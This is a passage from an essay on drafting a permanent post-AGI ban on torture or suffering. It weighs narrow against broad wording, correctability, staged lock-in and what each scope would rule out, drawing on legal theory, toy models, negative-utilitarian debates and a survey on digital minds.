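Every repair to a severity threshold adds a margin, a time limit or a test, and later interpreters can misread each one. A drafter who fears misreading more than evasion might instead write a narrow, precise rule like "Nobody may burn a prisoner" rather than "Nobody may be cruel". She would give up moral coverage (the share of what is seriously bad that a ban forbids) to gain specifiability (the precision that lets later interpreters apply a rule as its authors meant).

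### Rules and standards

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by whether lawmakers decide what the law forbids before people act or leave courts to decide it afterwards. Rules usually take more work to write, but standards are harder to apply because people have to guess what they require and courts have to work it out. People are more likely to comply with a rule because they can find out more easily what it requires.

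On this analysis, a law that applies to a great many acts should be a precise rule. Suppose that 10,000 people spend ten years drafting a detailed ban, and that under a vague one an official would need an extra hour for each decision. At 2,000 working hours a year, the drafting takes 200 million hours, so the detailed ban saves time overall after 200 million decisions, or about one for every forty people alive today. A permanent ban would pass that number early in its history.

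But a rule need not be narrow, and a standard need not be subtle. In an encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997), Kaplow treats the amount of detail in a law as a separate choice from when the law gets its content. A tax code draws far more distinctions than a jury would if somebody simply asked it what tax was appropriate. A drafter therefore has at least four options:

| | Content known in advance | Content left to later judges |
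|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | "Nobody may burn a prisoner" | "Nobody may torture a prisoner" |
| **Broad** | A code setting out how to treat every known kind of being | "Nobody may be cruel" |

The long code would be both broad and precise, but it could list only the beings and methods known when it was written. It fails as a permanent text because, unlike an ordinary law, it could not be updated by a legislature.

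Kaplow also points out that most drivers ignore a complicated law on routes for hazardous loads, while hauliers study it. Similarly, a long annex to a permanent ban would do little harm to parents if it mattered mainly to interrogators and makers of artificial minds. Vagueness has a worse effect. When finding out what the law requires takes too much time or money, people with little to gain may give up harmless activities, while people with much to gain may go ahead anyway. A ban on "cruelty" might discourage a hospital from trying a painful new therapy but fail to stop a company with billions at stake.

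### The uncertain fringe of any rule

No wording removes all doubt. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (quoted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*), imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. He says the rule plainly forbids a car, then asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. He concludes that a general word needs "a core of settled meaning" but will also have a "penumbra of debatable cases".

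Lon Fuller doubted that even the core cases were settled. Schauer recounts Fuller's reply in the *New York University Law Review*. Suppose some patriots want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary language, but it is hard to believe that anyone wrote the rule to keep out memorials. Researchers who trigger cluster headaches in volunteers pose a similar problem for the narrow ban.

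In ordinary law, some doubt about borderline cases is useful. Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the “open texture” of language*, notes that Hart counted it an advantage because it lets judges apply a rule sensibly to situations lawmakers could not foresee. But in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law*, Hart also says that law depends on a widely shared ability to recognise particular acts as instances of general classes. Nobody can ensure that people will share that ability for a million years. They will probably still recognise when a prisoner is being burned, but they may have quite different ideas about what is degrading.

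### Why permanence makes ambiguity expensive

When officials misread an ordinary law, a legislature can correct them. In December 2005, seven months after Steven Bradbury's memorandum exempted the CIA's interrogations from Article 16, Congress forbade cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of any prisoner in American custody, wherever he was held. Government lawyers still concluded in 2007 that six techniques were legal, and a new president banned them in 2009. The correction was slow and took several attempts, but each attempt used an ordinary procedure that would not be available under a permanent ban.

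Suppose that in any century there is a 1% chance that interpreters adopt a seriously wrong reading of the law. If a legislature takes a century on average to correct the mistake, they will read the law correctly about 99% of the time. If nobody can ever correct it, they will read the law correctly for about 63% of the first 10,000 years and only 1% of the first million. To reach 95% over a million years, the chance of a lasting mistake would have to be about one in 100,000 per century.

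"Correctly" here means as the authors intended, which isn't always best, as the Selmouni case showed. The calculation also leaves out judges who correct themselves. Still, a drafter who wants her meaning to last has a strong reason to prefer words that leave little to interpret.

### A model of coverage and precision

As an invented example, suppose the seriously bad things that would happen without a ban add up to 100 points. A narrow ban covers 40 of them, and interpreters read it correctly 95% of the time. A broad ban covers all 100, but they read it correctly only 30% of the time. If a misread ban prevents nothing, the narrow ban prevents 0.95 × 40 = 38 points and the broad one 0.30 × 100 = 30. The broad ban would do better if interpreters read it correctly more than 38% of the time.

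So far the model ignores good things that a ban wrongly forbids. Suppose that half of all misreadings are too strict, and that a strict misreading, if it lasted the whole time, would destroy good things worth K points. The score for a ban with coverage C and reliability r is then

C × r − K × (1 − r) ÷ 2

| K | Narrow ban | Broad ban | Reliability the broad ban needs to match the narrow one |
|---|---|---|---|
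| 0 | 38 | 30 | 38% |
| 40 | 37 | 16 | 47.5% |
| 100 | 35.5 | −5 | 57% |
| 400 | 28 | −110 | 76% |

Once K passes about 86, having no ban is better than having the broad one. As K grows, the reliability the broad ban needs approaches 95%, the same as the narrow ban's. So anyone who thinks an over-strict permanent rule could ruin the future should accept a broad ban only if interpreters would read it almost as reliably as a narrow one.

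The model undervalues the broad ban because it ignores that an over-strict reading would probably still prevent the cruelty the ban was meant for. If we count that, the broad ban scores 65 − 0.35K and the narrow ban 39 − 0.025K, so the narrow ban scores higher only if K is more than 80. A reading that forbade painful sports would do far less harm than that, and one that forbade all births would do far more.

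The result depends most on the 40% figure, which is a forecast. It may be too low for a ban on deliberate torture if sadists and tyrants cause most of the worst future suffering, but even 1% may be too high if that suffering comes mainly from farming, industry and nature. With K at 0, the narrow ban beats the broad one only if it covers at least 32 points.

### Storing minds instead of words

Finnveden and colleagues think that AGI could preserve far more than the text of a ban. Before the ban took effect, an AI system could spend a long time discussing edge cases with the people adopting it and learn why they wanted it. In hard cases, a fresh copy of that system would act as judge, as in MacAskill's sketch. The machines enforcing the ban would only need to want to follow the judge's decisions and to ask when unsure, even if they did not fully understand the ban. Officials could give several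 copies the same evidence in different orders, and if the verdicts differed, they would know that something irrelevant had influenced the judges.

If this worked, the argument for precision would fail. For example, if K were 40 and this raised the broad ban's reliability to 90%, the broad ban would score 88 and the narrow one 37.

It might not work so well. Finnveden and colleagues point out that most goals depend on other concepts, and that nobody knows what happens to a goal when those concepts change. A judge trained on today's idea of a person might not know what to do about a mind that splits into a thousand copies and merges again. It would need to learn a lot about the new world before judging anything, and whoever summarised that world could sway its judgments. The judges might also be able to suffer. Finnveden and colleagues admit that constantly resetting and testing human minds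 would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might matter morally too, although it may be possible to design ones that come to no harm.

A faithful judge would also preserve its makers' mistakes, as would a system that had stored the European Court's 1978 reading of torture. The broad ban covers 100 points only if its authors know everything that is seriously bad and condemn nothing good.

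### Narrow and still vague

A narrow ban is often less precise than it looks. The words "extreme" and "intended" have borderline cases too, as the American memoranda and Knobe's chairman showed. In the simplest version of the model, the narrow ban loses its lead if interpreters read it correctly less than 75% of the time. A drafter could replace the vague words with a list of forbidden acts, such as burning, near-drowning and electric shocks, but a torturer could invent a method that isn't on the list. A truly precise ban may therefore cover well under 40 points.

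Readers may also take a narrow text as permission for whatever it leaves out. Lawyers call this inference *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, meaning that to mention one thing is to exclude others. The Americans who drafted the Bill of Rights added the Ninth Amendment to prevent it, so that a list of certain rights couldn't be used to deny others. Courts have seldom relied on that amendment, so a similar clause in the ban would be weak protection. Suppose that ordinary laws would have prevented 15 of the 60 points that the narrow ban doesn't cover. If people repealed those laws because the permanent text seemed to settle the matter, the narrow ban would lose 15 points, nearly twice its 8-point lead.

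### Designs between the extremes

A drafter doesn't have to choose one text and freeze all of it. These are the main alternatives:

| Design | If the ban is too narrow | If the ban is too wide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed core with an amendable outer layer | Later laws add to the outer layer | Later laws can trim only the outer layer | A hostile government can empty the outer layer |
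| Ban that people can widen but not narrow | Later generations extend it for good | Nobody can repair it | Mistaken extensions accumulate |
| Ban with an expiry date | The next version can be wider | The next version can be narrower | Protection can lapse |
| Unamendable clause in a constitution | Ordinary law can add to it | Judges can read it down, or people can replace the constitution | Its content depends on the judges |

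The fixed core with an outer layer does well in the model. Suppose the narrow ban is the core, and good ordinary laws cover the other 60 points but are in force only a third of the time. The core prevents 38 points and the outer laws prevent 20, for a total of 58, and later legislatures can repeal any outer law that turns out to be a mistake. But the beings who depend on the outer layer get much weaker protection.

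A ban that people can only widen seems suitable because past generations usually recognised too few victims, but it can't be narrowed if a majority widens it too far. Suppose that in any century there is a 1% chance that a temporary majority adopts some disastrous extension, such as a ban on all births. Over 10,000 years, the chance of this happening at least once is 63%. The drafter could require majorities in three successive centuries before an extension became permanent. If each century's mistakes were independent, that would reduce the chance to about 0.01%. They probably wouldn't be independent, because people who grow up under a provisional extension may come to find it natural.

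The American constitution of 1787 put an expiry date on its protection of the slave trade. It barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808, and barred amendments to that provision until the same year. Congress banned the imports from the first day it could. In 1861, Congress approved an amendment that would have protected slavery inside the states from any future amendment, with no end date, but too few states ratified it. An expiry date limits the damage from a moral mistake, but it also lets people who profit from cruelty wait for a good rule to end.

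Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law of 1949 is the best-known unamendable clause. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers can change most of the constitution, but no amendment may affect the country's federal structure or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters remembered that in 1933 the Reichstag had used an amendment procedure to give Hitler's government the power to make laws.

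Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law protects broad principles, so judges have to supply much of their content. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court considered an amendment that let officials tap telephones without telling the people concerned or allowing them to go to court. Five judges found it compatible with Article 79(3), and three dissented. In 2006 the court relied partly on human dignity to strike down a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, a case nobody had in mind in 1949. This is some evidence that a vague clause can work for decades if good courts apply it well. But the court is part of the democracy that the clause is supposed to protect, and Article 146 allows the German people to adopt a new constitution, so even this clause isn't fully permanent.

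### Committing early or waiting

Most people who worry about lock-in would put off lasting agreements until people have had time to learn and reflect. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) accepts much of that worry but argues that some good agreements, like insurance, are possible only while people don't know how things will turn out.

The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose that each has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage, that the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and that each side cares about the order of magnitude of what it gets. Each would value the gamble no more than a guaranteed 100 units, so an agreement to take 5,000 each is far better for both. Together they would get 9,800 units more than they need to accept the deal. This surplus drops to about 6,000 if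 one side's chance rises to 90%, and to under 900 at 99%. Forethought considers such deals promising but hard to enforce, and is more cautious about letting individuals trade away their future wealth. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of national wealth, and most people sold them almost immediately for trivial sums.

The paper is about sharing resources, but part of its reasoning also applies to a ban on torture. Two powers that don't know which of them will dominate both have a selfish reason to forbid torturing the losers. Once one of them is sure to win, it loses that reason. This supports an early ban that protects each signatory's people from the other. The argument gives much less support for protecting hens or artificial minds, because no negotiator risks becoming one. A ban that covers them has to rest on conscience, and it would be better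 informed if there were more time to study which beings can suffer.

Forethought's deals about moral questions suggest a way to write a ban without knowing which beings can suffer. Two people could agree now that one will pay the other if a particular theory of consciousness turns out to be right, and name an AI model to decide, provided it first passes agreed tests of fairness. A permanent ban could work the same way. It would protect humans and other mammals from the start, and would cover insects or programs if an agreed process later found that they could suffer. People who disagree about insects today could sign it, although they would probably argue about the process instead.

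Forethought also suggests clauses that would void a deal if a later arbiter found that it had been unwise given what people could have known when they made it, not merely if they came to regret it. In a permanent ban, such a clause would help with drafting mistakes, but it would also let whoever controlled the arbiter end the ban by ruling that it had been unwise.

People can adopt the narrow ban now and keep studying the rest, provided that it doesn't block later additions. Suppose, though, that they had to choose between the narrow ban, which prevents 38 points, and waiting fifty years to write one that prevents 60, and that a hostile power might take over first and rule out any ban. Waiting would be the better gamble if the chance of a takeover were below about 37%. The ban could also become permanent in stages, like the government in MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity. It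 could start with an ordinary route to repeal and lose it as people grew more confident in its scope. The drafters would have to decide in advance what evidence would justify each step, because a government used to the ban might otherwise make it permanent out of habit.

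## What each scope would rule out of the future

Drafters who make a ban permanent in stages must decide at each stage whether the ban takes away anything they would miss. The table shows how the five model bans apply to seven cases, with suffering defined as felt unpleasantness and without the exceptions and repairs that a careful drafter might add.

| Case | Narrow | Deliberate-harm | Foreseen-harm | Duty-to-prevent | Widest |
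|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court has a suspect burned to get a confession | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Nurses change a burned child's dressings, causing minutes of agony to prevent days of it | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Breach either way | Breach either way |
| A decent prison imposes hardship as punishment | Allowed | Forbidden | Contested | Contested | Forbidden |
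| Wardens keep people out of a nature reserve and leave the animals alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Contested | Forbidden |
| A million ordinary people settle a new planet and raise families | Allowed | Allowed | Contested | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Digital minds get bored, jealous and sad as humans do, but can't be in agony | Allowed | Contested | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| A civilization could relieve agony on a distant planet but ignores it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

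### The contested entries

Under the foreseen-harm ban, the nurses have to stop, because the pain they cause crosses the threshold and letting the infection spread is only an omission. Under the duty-to-prevent ban, letting the infection spread is also a breach, so the nurses break the ban whether they continue or stop. Both bans allow an ordinary injection, but under the widest ban a sore arm is a breach, and so is the measles that the injection would have prevented.

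The deliberate-harm ban forbids prison only if the hardship is intended. A government could keep the same people in the same cells to protect the public, and their misery would then be a side effect. It would probably rewrite its sentencing laws and change little else. Under the foreseen-harm ban, whether prison is allowed depends on scale, because a system with a million inmates is practically certain to drive some of them to extreme despair. The duty-to-prevent ban also covers people whom released prisoners would torment, so closing the prisons might be a breach too.

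The settlers break the foreseen-harm ban only if starting a life counts as causing the suffering in it. The duty-to-prevent ban applies whoever causes the suffering. The settlers could prevent their children's worst suffering by having no children, so having them would breach this ban unless the settlers' medicine could stop every agony.

Whether a ban on deliberate harm would rule out the digital minds' low moods depends on why they have them. If a mind is sad because it cares about its friends, nobody has inflicted the sadness on it. If its makers use disappointment to teach it, they are using suffering as a means, as is a mother who sends her son to his room so that he will feel sorry. An exception for consent would allow boxing and horror films, but not the boy's punishment.

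The reserve is contested because its wardens are excused only while people don't know how to relieve wild animals' suffering without making things worse. Once people learn how, the reserve as we know it becomes illegal.

### What one mistake could cost

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that a future could please everyone in it and still lose most of the value it could have had. Two of the mistakes it lists bear on the scope of a ban. One is that a liberal society might ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural or disruptive, much as nearly every country bans most recreational drugs. A ban on suffering that is too wide risks this mistake. The other is that the society might tolerate some suffering for the sake of autonomy when suffering ought to weigh extremely heavily, which is the risk of a ban that is too narrow.

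MacAskill and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, the average future scores about 0.03. If one factor is the absence of suffering and another is personal freedom, a ban that guaranteed a perfect score on suffering would double the average to about 0.06. If the same ban held freedom at 0.1, the average would fall to about 0.01, lower than with no ban. If it held freedom at 0.25, the average would be the same as with no ban.

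The scores in this toy model never go below zero, so a future full of torture counts as merely worthless. The model therefore undervalues any ban that prevents the very worst outcomes.

How much would be lost under a ban also depends on what one thinks is valuable. The widest ban needs two columns, because a civilization could comply either by leaving nobody alive or by redesigning every mind so that it can't suffer.

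| What matters | Lost under the narrow ban | Lost under the widest ban, nobody left | Lost under the widest ban, minds redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness minus suffering, without limit | Almost nothing | Nearly everything, if most lives are good | Nothing, if the new minds are as happy |
| Good and bad counted separately, with a ceiling on the good | Nothing, but accidental suffering may spoil the total | All the good | Nothing |
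| Knowledge, love and achievement as well as feeling | Nothing | Everything | Unknown, perhaps a great deal |
| Wild nature for its own sake | Nothing | Most of it | Most of it |
| Only suffering | Nothing, but most suffering remains | Nothing | Nothing |

If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, a ban would lose the most value by stopping space settlement. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. On this view, a foreseen-harm ban that made settlement illegal would lose nearly all achievable value, even if everyone at home welcomed it.

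People who count good and bad separately reach almost the opposite conclusion. Suppose good and bad weigh equally, and one happy solar system already gets more than halfway to the ceiling on good. A civilization that filled all 10^22 reachable stars would then lose more than half of the achievable value if one part in 10^22 of it were bad. The narrow ban can't come close to that standard, since accidents alone would produce more bad than it allows. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as a sign of how demanding such views are. If bad is subtracted from good before the ceiling applies, a future with a fair amount of suffering can still be close to the best, and wide bans lose much of their appeal.

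MacAskill's personal estimate, allowing for moral uncertainty, is that suffering deserves roughly four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If the weight is ten and agony ruins one life in 10,000, an empty world would be better than a mixed one only if the ruined life held at least about 1,000 times as much suffering as a good life holds happiness. If agony ruined one life in 100, it would need to hold only about 10 times as much, which is much easier to believe. Anyone who thinks that no happiness can make up for torture will reject this calculation.

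### Trade and threats

People who care about suffering could also get what they want through trade, without a ban. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, people with common-sense values keep the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, take every other galaxy. Both groups get nearly everything they hoped for. Similarly, if most people care little about digital minds and improving the minds' lives is cheap, a minority who do care could pay for it. Trade would leave the prison, the settlement and the reserve open to negotiation, whereas a wide permanent ban would decide all three cases at once.

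Trade helps victims only if they have a sponsor willing to bargain for them, and sponsors can die out or run short of money. It also works badly for someone who thinks that agony anywhere spoils the whole future, because she can't give up any galaxy without risking agony there.

Trade between people with different values also makes threats possible. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can extort money from him by threatening to mistreat some. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if 1% of all resources went into carrying out worst-case threats, the value of the future would fall by only two percentage points, provided good and bad weigh equally. If bad weighs a hundred times as much as good, the future would be worse than extinction.

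Alice's cruelty would be deliberate, so the narrow ban, if enforced, would remove her worst threats with almost no loss to anyone who bargains honestly. This is a strong argument for the narrow ban, and people with very different values can accept it. The deliberate-harm ban would also remove her milder threats. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether any legal system could reliably prevent such threats and still be stable and acceptable to everyone.

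The duty-to-prevent ban could make extortion easier. If Alice is beyond the reach of the police and threatens to burn a prisoner unless officials pay her, the ban requires them to pay, because paying would prevent agony. They couldn't adopt a policy of never giving in unless the ban's text allowed them to count the future victims that policy would spare.

### Whether well-being could do the work of pain

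How much we would lose by redesigning minds depends on whether a life without suffering can be a full one. David Pearce, who proposed the rescue missions to other planets, thinks it can. On his website, HedWeb, he imagines descendants whose lowest moods may be richer than our best, and who find their way by "fine-textured gradients of intense emotional well-being". Suppose a woman's mood ranges from 70 to 100, where 0 is neutral. When she touches a hot stove, her mood drops from 95 to 70, and she pulls her hand away to raise it again, so the drop does the job that pain does now.

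In a 2025 interview with Ludwig Raal, Pearce described replacing the biology of involuntary suffering as an obligation. An obligation limited to involuntary suffering would still let people choose to suffer, which the widest ban would rule out.

People have been wrong before about which pains are necessary. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* reports that Zurich once outlawed anaesthesia because the city fathers regarded pain as a punishment for original sin. Charles Meigs, an American professor of obstetrics, defended labour pains as a healthy sign of the life force. Pearce suggests that the belief in indispensable emotional pain may one day sound as quaint. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't settle much, because pain serves little purpose during an operation, when the surgeon is already dealing with the injury, while guilt and grief may still be useful.

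The evidence from people who feel little pain is mixed. In 2019 researchers described a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who had little anxiety, no fear response and reduced sensitivity to pain. She had reached her seventies, which shows that someone can live a long life with very little pain, but she also got burns and cuts. Her case doesn't test Pearce's proposal, because her warning signal is weaker and he wants a different one.

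Pearce's civilization might not satisfy the widest ban, depending on what counts as suffering. It would on a hedonic account, because nobody in it ever feels bad. On Gloor's tranquilism, the woman at the stove suffers if she craves a return to 95, however pleasant 70 feels. On a preference account, her unmet wants also count as suffering.

Other people object that achievement, growth and freedom need suffering. The objection about achievement is the weakest, because a climb has to be difficult and the climber has to be able to fail, but she could presumably fail with a mood of 75. Growth is harder to judge. Some people say that a bad year made them kinder, and we don't know whether a slightly less blissful year would have done the same. Grief is harder still. A widower whose mood falls from 98 to 80 after the funeral might seem not to have loved his wife, although his descendants might see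 it differently. The widest ban would also limit freedom, because it would forbid people to leave a marriage for as long as leaving could break a spouse's heart.

These losses are not a good reason to allow agony. Someone who recovers from torture may find meaning in it, but that doesn't justify torturing anyone else. The losses come mainly from banning milder suffering, so they count against the widest ban and, to a lesser degree, the ban on deliberate harm.

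### The empty world

Extinction would end suffering faster than redesigning every mind. Karl Popper proposed minimising avoidable suffering instead of maximising happiness. R. N. Smart replied in 1958 by imagining a ruler who could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. If preventing suffering overrides everything else, the ruler ought to do so, and Smart asked whether this "benevolent world-exploder" wouldn't then be the saviour of mankind and of the animals.

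Popper can escape the objection because he held at least two other principles alongside this one. Smart's brother, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, later argued that it is uncharitable to read Popper as if he held only this one. But a permanent ban contains no other principles unless someone adds them.

None of the model bans forbids killing everyone painlessly, because nobody would suffer and nobody would be left to mourn. Under the narrow, deliberate-harm and foreseen-harm bans, only the ordinary law on murder would forbid the world-exploder from doing it. Read literally, the other two bans require him to kill everyone if he can't prevent future suffering in any other way. The duty-to-prevent ban requires this only when the suffering would be extreme, but the widest ban requires it even to prevent an afternoon of boredom. Counting frustrated preferences as suffering would protect people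 who want to go on living, but leaving them alive would frustrate other preferences, so he would break the ban either way.

Ajantaival (2022) defends views on which only bad experiences count, and he accepts part of the objection. On these views no outcome is better than an empty world, but a world of perfectly untroubled lives is equally good, and many more people share that ideal. He also accepts that if the only choice were between a world with one small trouble and no world at all, his view would favour no world. To make this less shocking, he asks us to imagine creating the world instead of sparing it, which removes our bias towards whatever already exists. He points out that rival views, on which enough happiness can make up for any suffering, imply that endless contentment is worse than a sufficiently vast paradise of bliss that ends in hell for its inhabitants.

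In practice Ajantaival opposes any attempt to empty the world. Nobody knows whether aliens would fill the space we left with more suffering. People who want to reduce suffering also need to cooperate with people who don't share their values, and eroding norms against violence is a major risk for suffering on a vast scale. He therefore recommends treating non-violence as absolute.

This is a good answer for a person, who can hold a theory of value and also follow a separate rule against killing. It is less reassuring for a permanent rule enforced by machines. His practical reasons depend on uncertainty about aliens and the need for allies, and a civilization that had explored its surroundings and had no rivals left would no longer have that uncertainty or need. A duty to prevent suffering would therefore have to include a ban on killing that takes priority over it. Even then, the machines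 could comply by painlessly sterilising everyone, so the duty would have to protect reproduction as well.

A drafter who gives suffering lexical priority can also avoid this problem by letting happiness break ties. *The Hedonistic Imperative* (Pearce and Joy, 2025) is a conversation that begins with a view of this kind, Pearce's lexical negative utilitarianism. With the tie-breaker, the drafter would prefer Pearce's blissful descendants to an empty planet, since neither contains any suffering, but would still prefer the empty planet to ours.

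### A trillion minds

All these losses grow with the population, and digital minds could make it grow very quickly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The median respondent gave a 40% chance that a computer system with subjective experience will exist by 2040, and a 65% chance by 2100.

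Respondents then had to assume that the first such mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040. They estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to match various numbers of humans in capacity for welfare. The last column uses an invented rate of one victim of extreme suffering in 10,000.

| Capacity equal to | Median estimate | Mean, leaving out "never" | Equivalent human victims |
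|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years | Probably none |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years | 100 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years | 100,000 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years | 100 million |

A trillion is about 120 times the present human population. If the medians are right, a ban adopted in the year of the first digital mind would apply mostly to digital minds within a decade. A ban drafted mainly with prisons and hospitals in mind would then be designed for only a tiny minority of those it covered.

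The medians call for caution. The means are much longer because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries, and Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably has too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Pearce, however, told Raal that no digital computer can be conscious, because none can solve the binding problem of how separate pieces of processing become one unified experience. If he is right, a ban on digital suffering would protect nobody, and its only downside would be the work of enforcing it.

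Respondents' median rating of how well these minds would fare was 5, or slightly positive, on a seven-point scale from strongly negative to strongly positive, but 20% expected more bad than good. Optimists cited designers who build in happiness and commercial demand for contented systems, while pessimists cited neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. So the widest ban might prevent a population that most of these experts expect to be all right or better. The narrow ban would not cover suffering caused by training unless somebody wanted that suffering.

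Many digital minds may also arise by accident. The median respondent expected humans to create 37% of them intentionally, although answers clustered near none, half and all. A foreseen-harm ban that required knowledge would not cover many of the accidental ones, though a duty of care might.

Only 8 of 65 respondents thought a moratorium on digital minds until 2040 would be bad. One argument against it was that it might become permanent, which would be a major loss if the minds' existence would have been a great good.

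### Who loses most

Under the narrow ban, torturers and rulers who govern by terror must give up their methods, but almost nobody else gives up anything. The beings it leaves unprotected lose the most: farmed animals in agony for the sake of cheap meat, wild animals, and digital minds whose makers never meant to hurt them.

Those victims are no better off under the deliberate-harm ban. It also rules out making wrongdoers suffer, which some people believe they deserve, and using mild unpleasantness to correct children, as some parents and teachers do.

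The foreseen-harm ban protects the farmed animals but still does not help wild animals. Taken literally, it would most harm patients who need treatment that hurts, such as the burned child, and the infants who would catch the disease if the health ministry withheld its vaccine. It may also harm people who want children, depending on what counts as causing a child's suffering.

The duty-to-prevent ban is the first to help wild animals. It would burden taxpayers, lovers of wilderness, anyone who would rather bear agony than accept relief, and would-be parents whose medicine can't fully protect a child from the banned suffering. Without a rule against killing, it would also put everyone alive at risk, because killing people would prevent their future suffering.

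The widest ban would rule out all the people who would have had ordinary lives with some bad days in them. If Pearce is right, minds happier than any of us could exist instead, but otherwise nobody would replace them.
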